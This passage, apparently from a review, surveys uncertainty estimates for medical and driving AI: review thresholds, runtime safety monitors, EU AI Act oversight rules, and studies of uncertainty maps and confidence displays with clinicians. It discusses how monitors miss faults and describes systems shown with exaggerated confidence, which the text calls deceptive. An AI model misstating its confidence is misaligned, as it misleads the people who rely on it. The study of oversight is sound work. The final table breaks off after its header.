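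| Uncertainty threshold | Bad outlines missed | Needless reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 33 | 199 | about 530 |
| 0.52 | 58 | 129 | about 710 |
| 0.60 | 87 | 83 | about 950 |

### Sorting cases into three groups

A hospital can also use two or more thresholds to sort cases by urgency. *Adaptive geometric-attention network for two-stage lung nodule segmentation and malignancy classification* (Sufyan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. The program accepted a nodule as benign without review if the probability of cancer was below 15% and the variance of the prediction was low. It marked a nodule as urgent if the probability was above 70% or the variance was high. The rest went to a radiologist as usual.

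| Group | Share of nodules | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as benign | 38.8% | 96.7% |
| Normal review | 41.7% | 85.4% |
| Urgent review | 19.5% | 91.2% |

The paper reports that this sorting would cut the share of cancers missed from 5.7% to 2.8% and reduce the radiologists' workload by 38.8%. But these figures come from a simulation on stored scans in which no clinician took part, so the lower miss rate depends on assumptions about what radiologists would find in the nodules sent to them.

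The figures for the unreviewed group also conflict. The program classifies every nodule in this group as benign, so an accuracy of 96.7% means that 3.3% of them are cancer. Yet the paper gives a missed cancer rate of 0.3% for the same group. Of every 1,000 nodules, 388 would go unreviewed, including about 13 cancers by the first figure or about 1 by the second. A hospital would need to know which figure is right before deciding whether to skip these reviews.

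### Does the person do better than the network?

Referring a case improves the result only if the person does better on it than the network. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with the language model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested factual and specialist knowledge, comprehension of long texts, and detection of deception. The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three to five people answered each question and rated their confidence. The researchers used 40% of the questions to calibrate both sets of ratings and choose thresholds for deciding whose answer to use.

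On the other 952 questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions and could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

A larger gain was possible. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so sending exactly those questions to the people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not identify these questions. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

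Xu and colleagues then tried to help people answer the questions on which the model was least confident by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Without this help, handing all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy on them by about 9 points compared with leaving them to the model.

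Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to settle on the model's first suggestion, even when the second was right. An oversight system needs people to correct the model's errors, and the evidence of benefit for that task is weak.

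The researchers also had the model split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with long texts but not with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who sees only the parts a model marks as doubtful can miss a problem the model has not recognised.

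These people were not experts, and the study used only one model. A radiologist may do much better than the network on the scans it refers, but a hospital has to measure this. Its doctors can read a sample of these scans without seeing the network's answers, and the hospital can then compare both sets of answers with a reliable diagnosis.

### Monitoring a network while it runs

A car may have to react before its driver can review an uncertain detection. In that case, high uncertainty has to trigger an automatic response, such as slowing down. Henne and colleagues describe a design in which a separate safety system monitors the network and switches to a verified fallback when it detects a fault.

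Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, explain what safety engineers would require of an uncertainty estimate used in this way. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole car, because a network by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. From these hazards, they work out which of the network's failures matter. They then have to do four things:

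1. List the possible faults in detail, such as "missed pedestrian" or "car mistaken for a pedestrian".
2. Design a way to detect each fault while the car is driving.
3. Design a reaction to each fault.
4. Measure how many of the faults the monitor detects, which the car safety standard ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage.

Diagnostic coverage corresponds to the sensitivity in the tuberculosis study, but engineers need a separate figure for each kind of fault. A monitor that detects 950 of 1,000 wrong distances but only 10 of 50 missed pedestrians has an overall coverage of 91%, even though it fails to detect 80% of the most dangerous faults.

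Aravantinos and Schlicht think measuring how many faults a threshold detects is more promising than establishing whether the uncertainty values are realistic. This makes sense because the car's reaction depends only on whether the estimate crosses the threshold. False alarms also matter, because braking for no reason can cause an accident. A monitor that checks ten images a second and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 would interrupt the drive every 100 seconds on average.

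A monitor reduces danger most when it fails independently of the network. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 1 of 100 scenes, and a monitor that checks the network's uncertainty overlooks 1 in 10 of these errors. Both then fail in 1 of 1,000 scenes. But the 1 in 10 rate may come from a test on other kinds of error. If the network misses the pedestrians because of glare, and its uncertainty stays low in 6 of every 10 such scenes, both fail in 6 of 1,000 scenes.

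When a network produces its own uncertainty estimate, the two are likely to fail together. Both depend on the same camera and training data, and often on the same weights. Monte Carlo dropout lets engineers draw many different outputs, but the same network produces them all, so this is not like repeating an experiment. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that such sampling therefore gives no guarantee. The networks in an ensemble have separate weights but can still make the same mistake, as they did on one of the kidney scans.

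A monitor is more likely to fail independently of the network if it uses different information. A car can compare the camera's detections with those from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and a hospital can use a checklist of expected organs to find a structure that every network has missed. Even then, engineers should measure the monitor's coverage on errors that the network actually makes, because multiplying failure rates from separate tests would ignore any failures the two share.

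### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Two of its articles directly concern what a display should show users, but neither requires an uncertainty estimate for each output.

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to understand its output and use it appropriately. The article also requires instructions that state the system's limitations and "the level of accuracy, including its metrics". Figures for the network as a whole, such as its average Dice score, appear to be enough to meet this second requirement.

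Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to the purpose of an uncertainty display. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or override its output
- stop it safely.

An uncertainty display could help people interpret the output and notice unusual cases. It could also encourage overreliance, so adding a display isn't enough to show that oversight works.

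Article 14 does not generally require a person to check every output. For remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other systems, oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. A review threshold could be part of that oversight, but the manufacturer would need good evidence about the cases that pass without review.

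These requirements don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover under Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU postponed these dates partly because the technical standards were late. Manufacturers that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so later ones could still include more on uncertainty.

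The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which changed the dates, also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only checks quality unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, so a system that inspects the print on shavers would probably not be high-risk. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product laws give equal protection. For medical devices, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the device rules and the list of product laws in Annex I, so a manufacturer needs to check which rules will cover its device before relying on the 2028 date.

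The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own sectors' rules. Car developers should consult ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, and aircraft developers should consult the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) work on machine learning. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance for medical devices that use AI. Developers should check whether each document calls for average performance figures or for an uncertainty estimate with every output.

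A manufacturer that supplies a review threshold should tell hospitals more than the threshold's positive predictive value. The 71% value from the tuberculosis study would mislead a hospital where only 5% of outlines are bad. To work out its own false alarms and missed errors, the hospital needs the sensitivity and specificity with their confidence intervals, the definition of a bad outline, and the share of test outlines that were bad.

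## Trying uncertainty maps with experts

A reviewer who receives a flagged outline still has to find what is wrong with it. An uncertainty map should speed up that search without leading her to overlook errors in areas marked as low uncertainty, but few researchers have tested this with people.

### Choosing what to display

The designer of a display has to choose between one warning light for a whole organ, one for each slice of the scan, and a colour at every voxel. The colours can vary continuously or have only two levels. On a two-level map with a cutoff of 0.10, uncertainties of 0.09 and 0.11 get different colours, while 0.11 and 0.45 get the same one. A continuous map shows these differences in proportion, but the reviewer has to decide which colours indicate too much uncertainty.

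Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, describe a simple way to give every patient's map the same colour scale in ordinary hospital software. They added a small block with a value of 0.5, the top of their scale, to the bottom of every slice. They saved the map in the format of a PET scan, which their treatment planning software could already overlay in colour on an MRI scan. A fixed scale hides small differences. If a patient's uncertainties are all below 0.05, the whole map looks blue.

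An opaque uncertainty map hides the scan that the reviewer needs to see, and a faint one is easy to overlook. Rogowski and colleagues let each oncologist adjust the map's opacity. That suits clinical work, but in an experiment the software should record the setting, because an oncologist who makes the map almost invisible provides little evidence about whether it helps.

### What radiotherapy staff prefer

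Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, showed ten mock-up displays to 16 clinicians at four hospitals in the Netherlands and Belgium. Ten were radiation oncologists and six were radiation therapists. They scored each display from 0 to 5. These are the averages for the four most popular displays and the three least popular:

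| Display | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Outline in two colours, with the doubtful stretches in red | 3.87 |
| One red or green light for the whole structure | 3.23 |
| Outline in continuous colours | 3.20 |
| Continuous map of the area around the outline | 3.11 |
| Red or green light for each slice, plus lines showing the radiation dose | 1.79 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 |

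Many of the clinicians said they had a "binary mind" and that percentages left too much room for interpretation. If a display did use percentages, they wanted an agreed threshold above which they could trust the network. Several groups suggested showing a single light for each structure, and a detailed map only if the light is red. This would save time but make silent failures harder to catch, because a structure with a confident error would get a green light and the reviewer might never open it.

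Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues worked with two clinicians from a Dutch proton therapy centre to study a system for finding errors in outlines. Both clinicians found the system's suggestions tiring and confusing, and wanted to check errors in order of their effect on the radiation dose. They disagreed about including the dose. One found it overwhelming, while the other thought it could help them ignore errors too far from the beam to matter.

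A continuous display did better in De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues' *Probability maps for deep learning based head and neck tumor segmentation* (2024). Nine experts tried a prototype that coloured each voxel by its probability of being tumour, and the oncologists preferred a rainbow colour scale. They also liked a slider that turned the map into a single outline at whatever probability they chose. The slider also reduces the map to two levels, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The tasks differed too, since Huet-Dastarac and colleagues' clinicians were thinking about checking a finished outline, while De Biase and colleagues' experts used the map to make a first outline. A probability map also differs slightly from an uncertainty map, because it places voxels with a 2% and a 98% probability of tumour near opposite ends of its scale, although the network's uncertainty is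 the same for both.

Preferences don't show whether a display helps people find errors. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues' mock-ups contained no real patients and no mistakes to find, so the clinicians could only guess how much time each display would save. Some also discussed the displays with each other before scoring them. Designers can measure performance instead, as *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* did for chest X-rays. The five trainee radiologists found the most abnormalities when the software both circled its findings and overlaid a heat map. These displays marked suspected disease rather than uncertainty, but the result shows that the format alone can change what people find.

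A display can also affect experts' opinions of a system differently from their decisions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of a network's output. Saliency maps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions and on overreliance was less clear. The same may well be true of uncertainty maps.

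### The Lund prostate study

At Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden, Rogowski and colleagues had oncologists edit real outlines with and without an uncertainty map, rather than only asking for their opinions. The researchers know of no earlier study of how such maps change oncologists' behaviour in a clinical setting.

They trained ten networks on different selections of 434 patients treated for prostate cancer. The networks outlined the prostate, which was the radiation target, and the rectum, which the radiation should spare. The average of the ten gave the outline. The standard deviation of their probabilities at each voxel gave the uncertainty map, coloured from blue for 0 to red for 0.5.

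Four oncologists, with 7 to 18 years' experience, each edited the outlines for 35 new patients without the map. At least four weeks later, they started again from the same unedited outlines, this time with the map. They also rated their confidence in the final outlines.

| Oncologist | Median time per patient without the map | Change with the map | Confidence with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 minutes (estimated) | None (estimated) | No significant change |
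| C | 4.5 minutes | −0.7 minutes (15%) | No significant change |
| D | 7.0 minutes | −1.0 minute (14%) | Lower |
| E | 6.0 minutes | −2.0 minutes (33%) | Slightly higher |

Oncologist D was the only one who didn't find the map helpful, but their ratings changed the most and their editing still got faster. A hospital that only asked staff whether they liked the map would have missed these changes.

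To find out where the edits were, Rogowski and colleagues compared each edited outline with the network's and looked up the uncertainty at every changed voxel. The main change was where uncertainty was lowest, between 0 and 0.1. There, the oncologists changed 50% fewer prostate voxels with the map than without it. The researchers had expected the map to draw the oncologists to areas of high uncertainty. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

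The researchers conclude that the oncologists trusted the network more in these areas. That extra trust is good only if the network was right there, and the study can't show whether it was. The researchers compared the edited outlines only with the network's outline and with each other, and had no independent standard for where the edge of the prostate really was.

Most of the missing edits were probably harmless. The network's outlines were already good, and oncologists changed them little even without the map, with a median Dice of 0.97 to 0.99 between the edited and original outlines. But a high median doesn't rule out a serious omission in an individual patient. For one patient, oncologist B changed the prostate outline substantially without the map (a Dice of 0.91 with the network's outline) and very little with the map (0.98). Either the larger correction was unnecessary, or the oncologist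 left out a necessary one when using the map.

The map may have had the opposite effect in another patient's case. Oncologist E included a highly uncertain area in the rectum's outline with the map but not without it, which made the outline more than 25% larger. Rogowski and colleagues think the map drew attention to this area. Again, nobody knows which outline was right.

Another risk is that a map of standard deviations stays blue wherever the networks output similar probabilities, even if none of those probabilities strongly favors one label. The oncologists may therefore have stopped editing some "low-uncertainty" voxels for which no network had a clear prediction.

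One oncologist warned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas, and the 50% drop suggests that experienced colleagues may hesitate too.

### How much of the change was practice?

The Lund oncologists always edited the 35 patients' cases first without the map and then with it. They may have been faster the second time because they remembered some cases or had already decided how much editing was worthwhile. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

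A rectal cancer study suggests that practice can have a large effect. Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, had six clinicians edit target outlines for ten patients in two sessions. ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, published a conference abstract with further details. The sessions were two months apart, and in each one a clinician edited five outlines with a map and five without, in random order, so practice could not favour either display.

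| Comparison | Median time per patient | Amount of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 4.1 minutes | Similar |
| With the map | 4.2 minutes | Similar |
| First session | 6.2 minutes | 3.0 cm³ |
| Second session | 3.4 minutes | 1.1 cm³ |

The map made no measurable difference, but editing time fell by 45% and the amount of editing by 63% from the first session to the second. Both drops are larger than those in Lund, so practice alone could explain the Lund results.

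One Lund result counts against practice as the whole explanation. The oncologists edited both organs in the same order of sessions, but only the prostate edits fell clearly. Practice alone should have reduced the rectum edits too, unless the rectum left less room for improvement. The map may therefore have had some effect, though its size is unknown.

The rectal study had only six clinicians, and their times varied widely, so it could easily have missed a saving of half a minute. The uncertainty map was also simulated. Five experts had outlined each patient, and the researchers chose one of these outlines at random, told the clinicians that a network had drawn it, and used the differences between the five as the map. This guaranteed a good outline and a meaningful map, but left few errors to find. The clinicians said that they trusted the maps little and used them mainly to confirm decisions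 they had already made. They thought the maps might be more useful for poor outlines, if they could learn to trust the maps.

Anyone with access to suitable experts could now check whether the missing edits in Lund were necessary. Researchers can request the *LUND-PROBE* dataset, which contains all four oncologists' outlines from both steps. A new group of experts could outline the 35 prostates without seeing the earlier outlines, and an analyst could then count how many real errors each oncologist left in place with and without the map. A quicker check would be to look for low-uncertainty areas that at least three of the four oncologists changed without the map and left alone with it. Edits that three oncologists agreed on would be less likely to reflect personal preference.

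### Higher trust is not better judgement

Duan and colleagues, who set the review threshold for spinal tuberculosis scans, also tested their uncertainty map with nine physicians. Three were residents (doctors still in specialist training), three were attending physicians and three were more senior. Each reviewed 30 outlines, 15 with the map and 15 without, in sessions at least a week apart. A third of the outlines were good, a third medium and a third poor.

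| Average | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues count the higher trust as a benefit. But a physician relies on the network appropriately only if she trusts the good outlines and distrusts the bad ones. An average over both can't show this. Suppose that 10 of every 15 outlines are acceptable and 5 are not. These invented results would all fit the published averages:

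| | Trust in 10 acceptable outlines | Trust in 5 bad outlines | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| With a map that improves judgement | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| With a map that causes overreliance | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

In the middle row, the map helps physicians tell good outlines from bad ones. In the bottom row, physicians trust all the outlines more, and their trust in the bad ones rises most. The published results don't report trust separately for good and bad outlines, so they are consistent with either row. The researchers could calculate this split from their existing data, which include each outline's Dice score.

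Physicians rated the outlines higher when they came with an uncertainty map, even though the map did not change the outlines and the two sets of 15 were meant to be comparable. This is concerning because the map may have made the outlines look better than they were, although physicians may instead have underrated the outlines shown without a map.

Trust rose most among the residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 among the most senior physicians. Duan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty maps are more valuable to less experienced doctors, but caution that three people per level are too few to establish this. The residents were also the group most at risk if the extra trust was misplaced.

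The shorter review times are equally ambiguous. Physicians may have used the map to go straight to the doubtful parts, or they may have skimmed because of it. They did not correct the outlines, so the study can't show how many errors they would have caught.

The most direct evidence on errors is that the map marked the faulty area in four of the five obvious failures (Dice below 0.70). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The result also doesn't show whether the physicians noticed the warnings, or what they thought of the outline in the case the map missed.

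### A randomised test against known answers

The best evidence that an uncertainty display can improve people's corrections comes from a study of driving images. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 120 people online to correct the boxes that a network had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Half were randomly assigned to see ordinary boxes, and the other half saw boxes with coloured borders, from blue for a certain position to red for an uncertain one. Each person corrected 15 images and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

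Unlike the Lund study, this one had an independent standard. Three of the researchers redrew the boxes on all 97 images. They added 430 boxes that were missing from the public labels and removed 41 wrong ones. They then measured how well each box matched the new standard, as the area that the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

| Boxes | Average match |
|---|---|
| Original public labels | 84.7% |
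| Network alone | 86.9% |
| People with ordinary boxes | 88.3% |
| People with coloured boxes | 89.0% |

The people without colours improved on the network by about 1.4 percentage points, and those with colours by about 2.1. Those with colours were also slightly faster, at 24.8 seconds per image compared with 26.7. This time difference is uncertain, because it was statistically significant only in a test that assumed the colours would not slow people down. After the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the network's boxes, the accuracy gain from the colours shrank to 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The gain remained significant on images of medium or high difficulty.

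The colours changed which boxes people edited. Without them, people were less likely to edit boxes the network was more uncertain about, perhaps because these often surround distant or partly hidden objects. With the colours, this trend reversed, and people edited more of the uncertain boxes and fewer of the certain ones.

The drop in edits to low-uncertainty boxes resembles the Lund result, and here the overall outcome was better. But an average over all boxes can improve even if people miss more of the confident errors, and the researchers did not report how many badly placed blue boxes each group left uncorrected. They warn that people may assume that a box with a blue border is correct, and they suggest regularly asking people to review some low-uncertainty boxes.

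The measure also covered only objects for which the network had drawn a box, so missed pedestrians had no effect on the score. The participants were not experts, and they worked for about 20 minutes on a task where mistakes harmed nobody, so the results may not carry over to oncologists who have edited outlines for years.

### A trial that could settle the matter

None of these studies measured how many harmful errors experts leave in place with and without an uncertainty map. A trial could measure this by giving experts outlines with known errors, some where the map is bright and some where it is dark.

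To plant errors, the researchers start with network outlines that experts have corrected, then move part of the border, leave out part of an organ or add tissue that doesn't belong to it. They place each error to fit the network's own uncertainty map, so the map still looks natural. The errors should imitate mistakes the network has really made, because a jagged or implausible edge would be too easy to spot. Each should also be large enough to change the treatment. Some outlines should have no planted error, so the researchers can measure how often people make a good outline worse.

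**Choosing the displays.** Every clinician uses three displays: the outline alone, the outline with the real map, and the outline with a control map that has an equally bright ring around every organ. The control map contains no information about where the errors are. If it helps as much as the real map, the benefit comes from a reminder to check the borders, not from the uncertainty estimate. The breast imaging study *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* had no separate control. It displayed the network's certainty only together with a heat map and always in the same order, so it could not isolate the effect of the certainty.

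**Randomising the order.** Each clinician has three sessions, one per display, in random order. The scans are different in each session, so nobody can reuse an edit they remember from an earlier one. Different clinicians see the same scan with different displays, so no display gets the easier scans by chance. The researchers label the two kinds of map A and B, because a clinician who finds the control map useless might otherwise stop trusting the real one too.

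**Setting the standard.** The researchers know which errors they planted, but the network's outlines may contain others. Several experts who are not in the trial therefore outline every organ without seeing the network's outline or the map. The researchers decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error. Rogowski and colleagues, for example, told their oncologists to ignore differences below 1 mm for the prostate and 2 mm for the rectum.

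**Counting the errors that remain.** The main outcome is the number of harmful errors left in the final outlines, counted separately for bright and dark areas. The researchers also count new errors and unnecessary edits, and measure time from screen recordings rather than estimating it. A questionnaire can cover trust and preference, but the answers should not decide the result.

The trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of the dark-area errors without a map and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50%. By a rough calculation that treats every error as independent, the trial would need about 390 chances to catch such an error with each display. With 40 clinicians, each would need about 10 dark-area errors per display. Adding 10 bright-area errors and 10 outlines without planted errors makes 30 scans per session and 90 in all. At five minutes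 per scan, each clinician would spend 7.5 hours, about as long as the slower Lund oncologists spent on their 70 edits.

Two thirds of these outlines would have a planted error, probably a far higher share than in routine work, and people may be more alert when they keep finding mistakes. If the map does well, a hospital should repeat the comparison with rarer errors before relying on the map.

The trial would use equal numbers of bright-area and dark-area errors, but a real network doesn't make them equally often. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of both kinds without the map. With it, they catch 90% of the errors in bright areas but only 40% of those in dark areas. For every 100 errors, the results would be:

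| Share of errors in dark areas | Caught without the map | Caught with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 80 |
| 40% | 60 | 70 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 60 | 50 |

The same map would therefore help at a hospital where most of the network's errors are in bright areas, but do harm at one where more than 60% of them are silent failures. Each hospital can measure what share of the errors are silent at its own site by comparing the network's map with expert outlines on a sample of its scans.

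## Trying confidence numbers and prediction sets with decision makers

Unlike an uncertainty map, a single confidence number doesn't show an oncologist where to look. When the number is low, all she can do is decide whether to follow the network or her own judgement. That decision improves the result only if she knows something the network doesn't.

### When a low number helps

Suppose a calibrated network answers 100 cases with 60% confidence in each, so 60 of its answers are right. If a person who would get 50 of these cases right decides for herself, the number of right answers falls from 60 to 50. If she would get 75 right, it rises to 75, even though the network's confidence is the same.

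It also matters how far her errors overlap with the network's:

| Person's accuracy | Both right | Only the network right | Only the person right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, wrong whenever the network is | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 50%, errors independent of the network's | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 75%, errors independent of the network's | 45 | 15 | 30 | 10 |

In the top row, she can't raise the total above 60, because she is never right when the network is wrong. In the middle row, the total could reach 80 even though she is less accurate than the network, but only if she knew in each case which of them was right. The confidence number can't help with that, because it is 60% in all 100 cases. She needs some other clue, such as the patient's history.

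Hullman and colleagues reach the same conclusion from decision theory. If a person has no information that the network lacks, she can't do better than follow a calibrated network, so full automation should give the best decisions. If she has extra information, the network's probability is no longer the right one for her to use. Suppose a network gives a slide a 60% chance of being abnormal, which is odds of 1.5. The cytopathologist also knows of an earlier test result that is three times as common among patients with abnormal slides as among others. If the image doesn't already reflect that result, the odds become 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, a probability of 82%.

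Few doctors will do this calculation for every patient, but a laboratory can get a similar answer by counting. Suppose it looks up 100 past slides that the network rated 60% likely to be abnormal. The cytopathologist had judged 50 of them abnormal, and 40 of those were. She had judged the other 50 normal, and 20 of those were abnormal. If the software records her judgement of a new slide first, it can replace the network's 60% with 80% if she judged the slide abnormal, or 40% if she judged it normal. Hullman and colleagues argue that a combined probability of this kind is the most informative one to show someone with knowledge of her own.

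### The first experiments

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct N times out of 10".

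People relied on the model more when its confidence was high, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing its answer. But their decisions did not become more accurate. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute the lack of improvement to people struggling with the same cases the model was unsure about. This is similar to the situation in the top row of the table above.

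The researchers also tried to give half of the people extra knowledge by having them work with a model that did not use marital status and telling them so. But that model was 83% accurate, compared with 84% for the full one, so knowing marital status could hardly have helped people correct many errors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier experiments on explanations, in which people often did better with the model's help than without it, but worse than the model alone. In a test with fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. In one comparison from Zhang and colleagues' study, the corresponding figures were 65%, 75% and 73%.

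Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On all three tasks, people with the model's help did better than people alone or the model alone. Adding explanations to the confidence number did not significantly improve their results. With explanations, people accepted more of the model's answers, which raised their accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The people without explanations also saw the confidence number, so the experiment doesn't show how much the number itself contributed.

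Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave some people only the AI's answer and others the answer with a probability for every option. In each group, the AI was right on 6 of 10 questions. On visual puzzles, people without AI help were right 24.6% of the time. People shown probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, which was not clearly better than the AI's own 60% or the groups given other kinds of help. On logic questions from the law school admission test, people scored 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% without them. Both scores were below the AI's 60%, which means many people must have rejected right answers.

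Explanations written by a language model raised people's accuracy on the logic questions to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. People can check the steps of a logical argument, so an explanation may help them spot a wrong answer when a probability doesn't. People given explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, were right only 55.5% of the time. Even with the language model's explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, so a larger study would need to confirm the difference.

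### Exaggerating the confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer could exaggerate the confidence shown with it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people use AI advice, then used its predictions to adjust the confidence people saw. In four tasks with hundreds of participants, showing exaggerated confidence improved people's final answers. The measure of improvement included people's confidence as well as their accuracy.

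Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 cases and a person alone is right on 50. If she follows the network on 60% of the cases, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, she gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 right. If the display shows the network's confidence as 95% instead of 80%, and she therefore follows it on 90% of the cases, she gets 77 right, but she also follows 18 of the network's 20 wrong answers instead of 12.

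The main objection to showing people a false confidence number is that it is dishonest. Zhang and colleagues say it is deceptive to increase people's trust in an inferior model, and a false number is deceptive even if the model is good. It can also do harm when people use it for a task other than the one the designer tuned it for. A doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy may choose differently if she sees a 95% chance of cancer rather than 80%. The AI Act's oversight rules will also require that she be able to interpret the output correctly, which she could not do with a false number.

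The benefit may not last either. Once doctors notice that only 80% of the answers marked "95%" are right, they may discount every number on the display. A hospital that thinks its staff overrule the network too often can give them the figures instead.

### How clinicians respond

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a network with 116 clinicians, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians worked alone in the first phase, saw the network's diagnoses in the second, and also saw its explanations and whether it was confident in the third. Their accuracy was 66.2%, then 72.3%, then 73.2%, and the last increase could be due to chance.

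In the last phase, their average trust in the network's diagnosis was 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Trust varied far more with whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Across the two phases with the network, it averaged 7.55 when the network's diagnosis matched their own and 4.8 when it didn't.

A clinician who is wrong about a third of the time when working alone can't reliably judge the network by whether it agrees with her. She will distrust it when it could correct her and trust it when they are both wrong. But trust ratings don't measure what the clinicians did. They may have examined the low-confidence cases more carefully without rating their trust any lower. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the network was confident (7.82 compared with 7.69).

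Experts who have already made up their minds may also ignore the network. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked 12 British radiographers to diagnose X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. The radiographers then saw a heat map of what had influenced the network, followed by its diagnosis of "pathology" or "no pathology". Neither included an uncertainty estimate.

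In 216 responses, radiographers said only twice that they would change their diagnosis, and 35 times that they might. When they had found something abnormal, they completely disagreed with the location on the heat map 46% of the time. The network's output matched the radiographers' majority opinion on 26 of 30 examinations, so they seldom had a reason to reconsider. The study used that majority opinion as the right answer, so it can't show whether they should have changed their minds more often.

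### Uncertainty in words

Language models can also express uncertainty in a sentence. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read the model's message after each move and decided whether to accept the move, undo it or ask for more detail. Only 36% of the moves were right.

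The researchers gave five groups different information. The first got the model's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. The second also got an exact description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth got that description plus a hedge, a phrase expressing doubt, on some moves. For the third group, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For the fourth, they used the model's own uncertainty to decide which moves to hedge. The fifth group got the original message but could see the board.

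| Information | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 moves |
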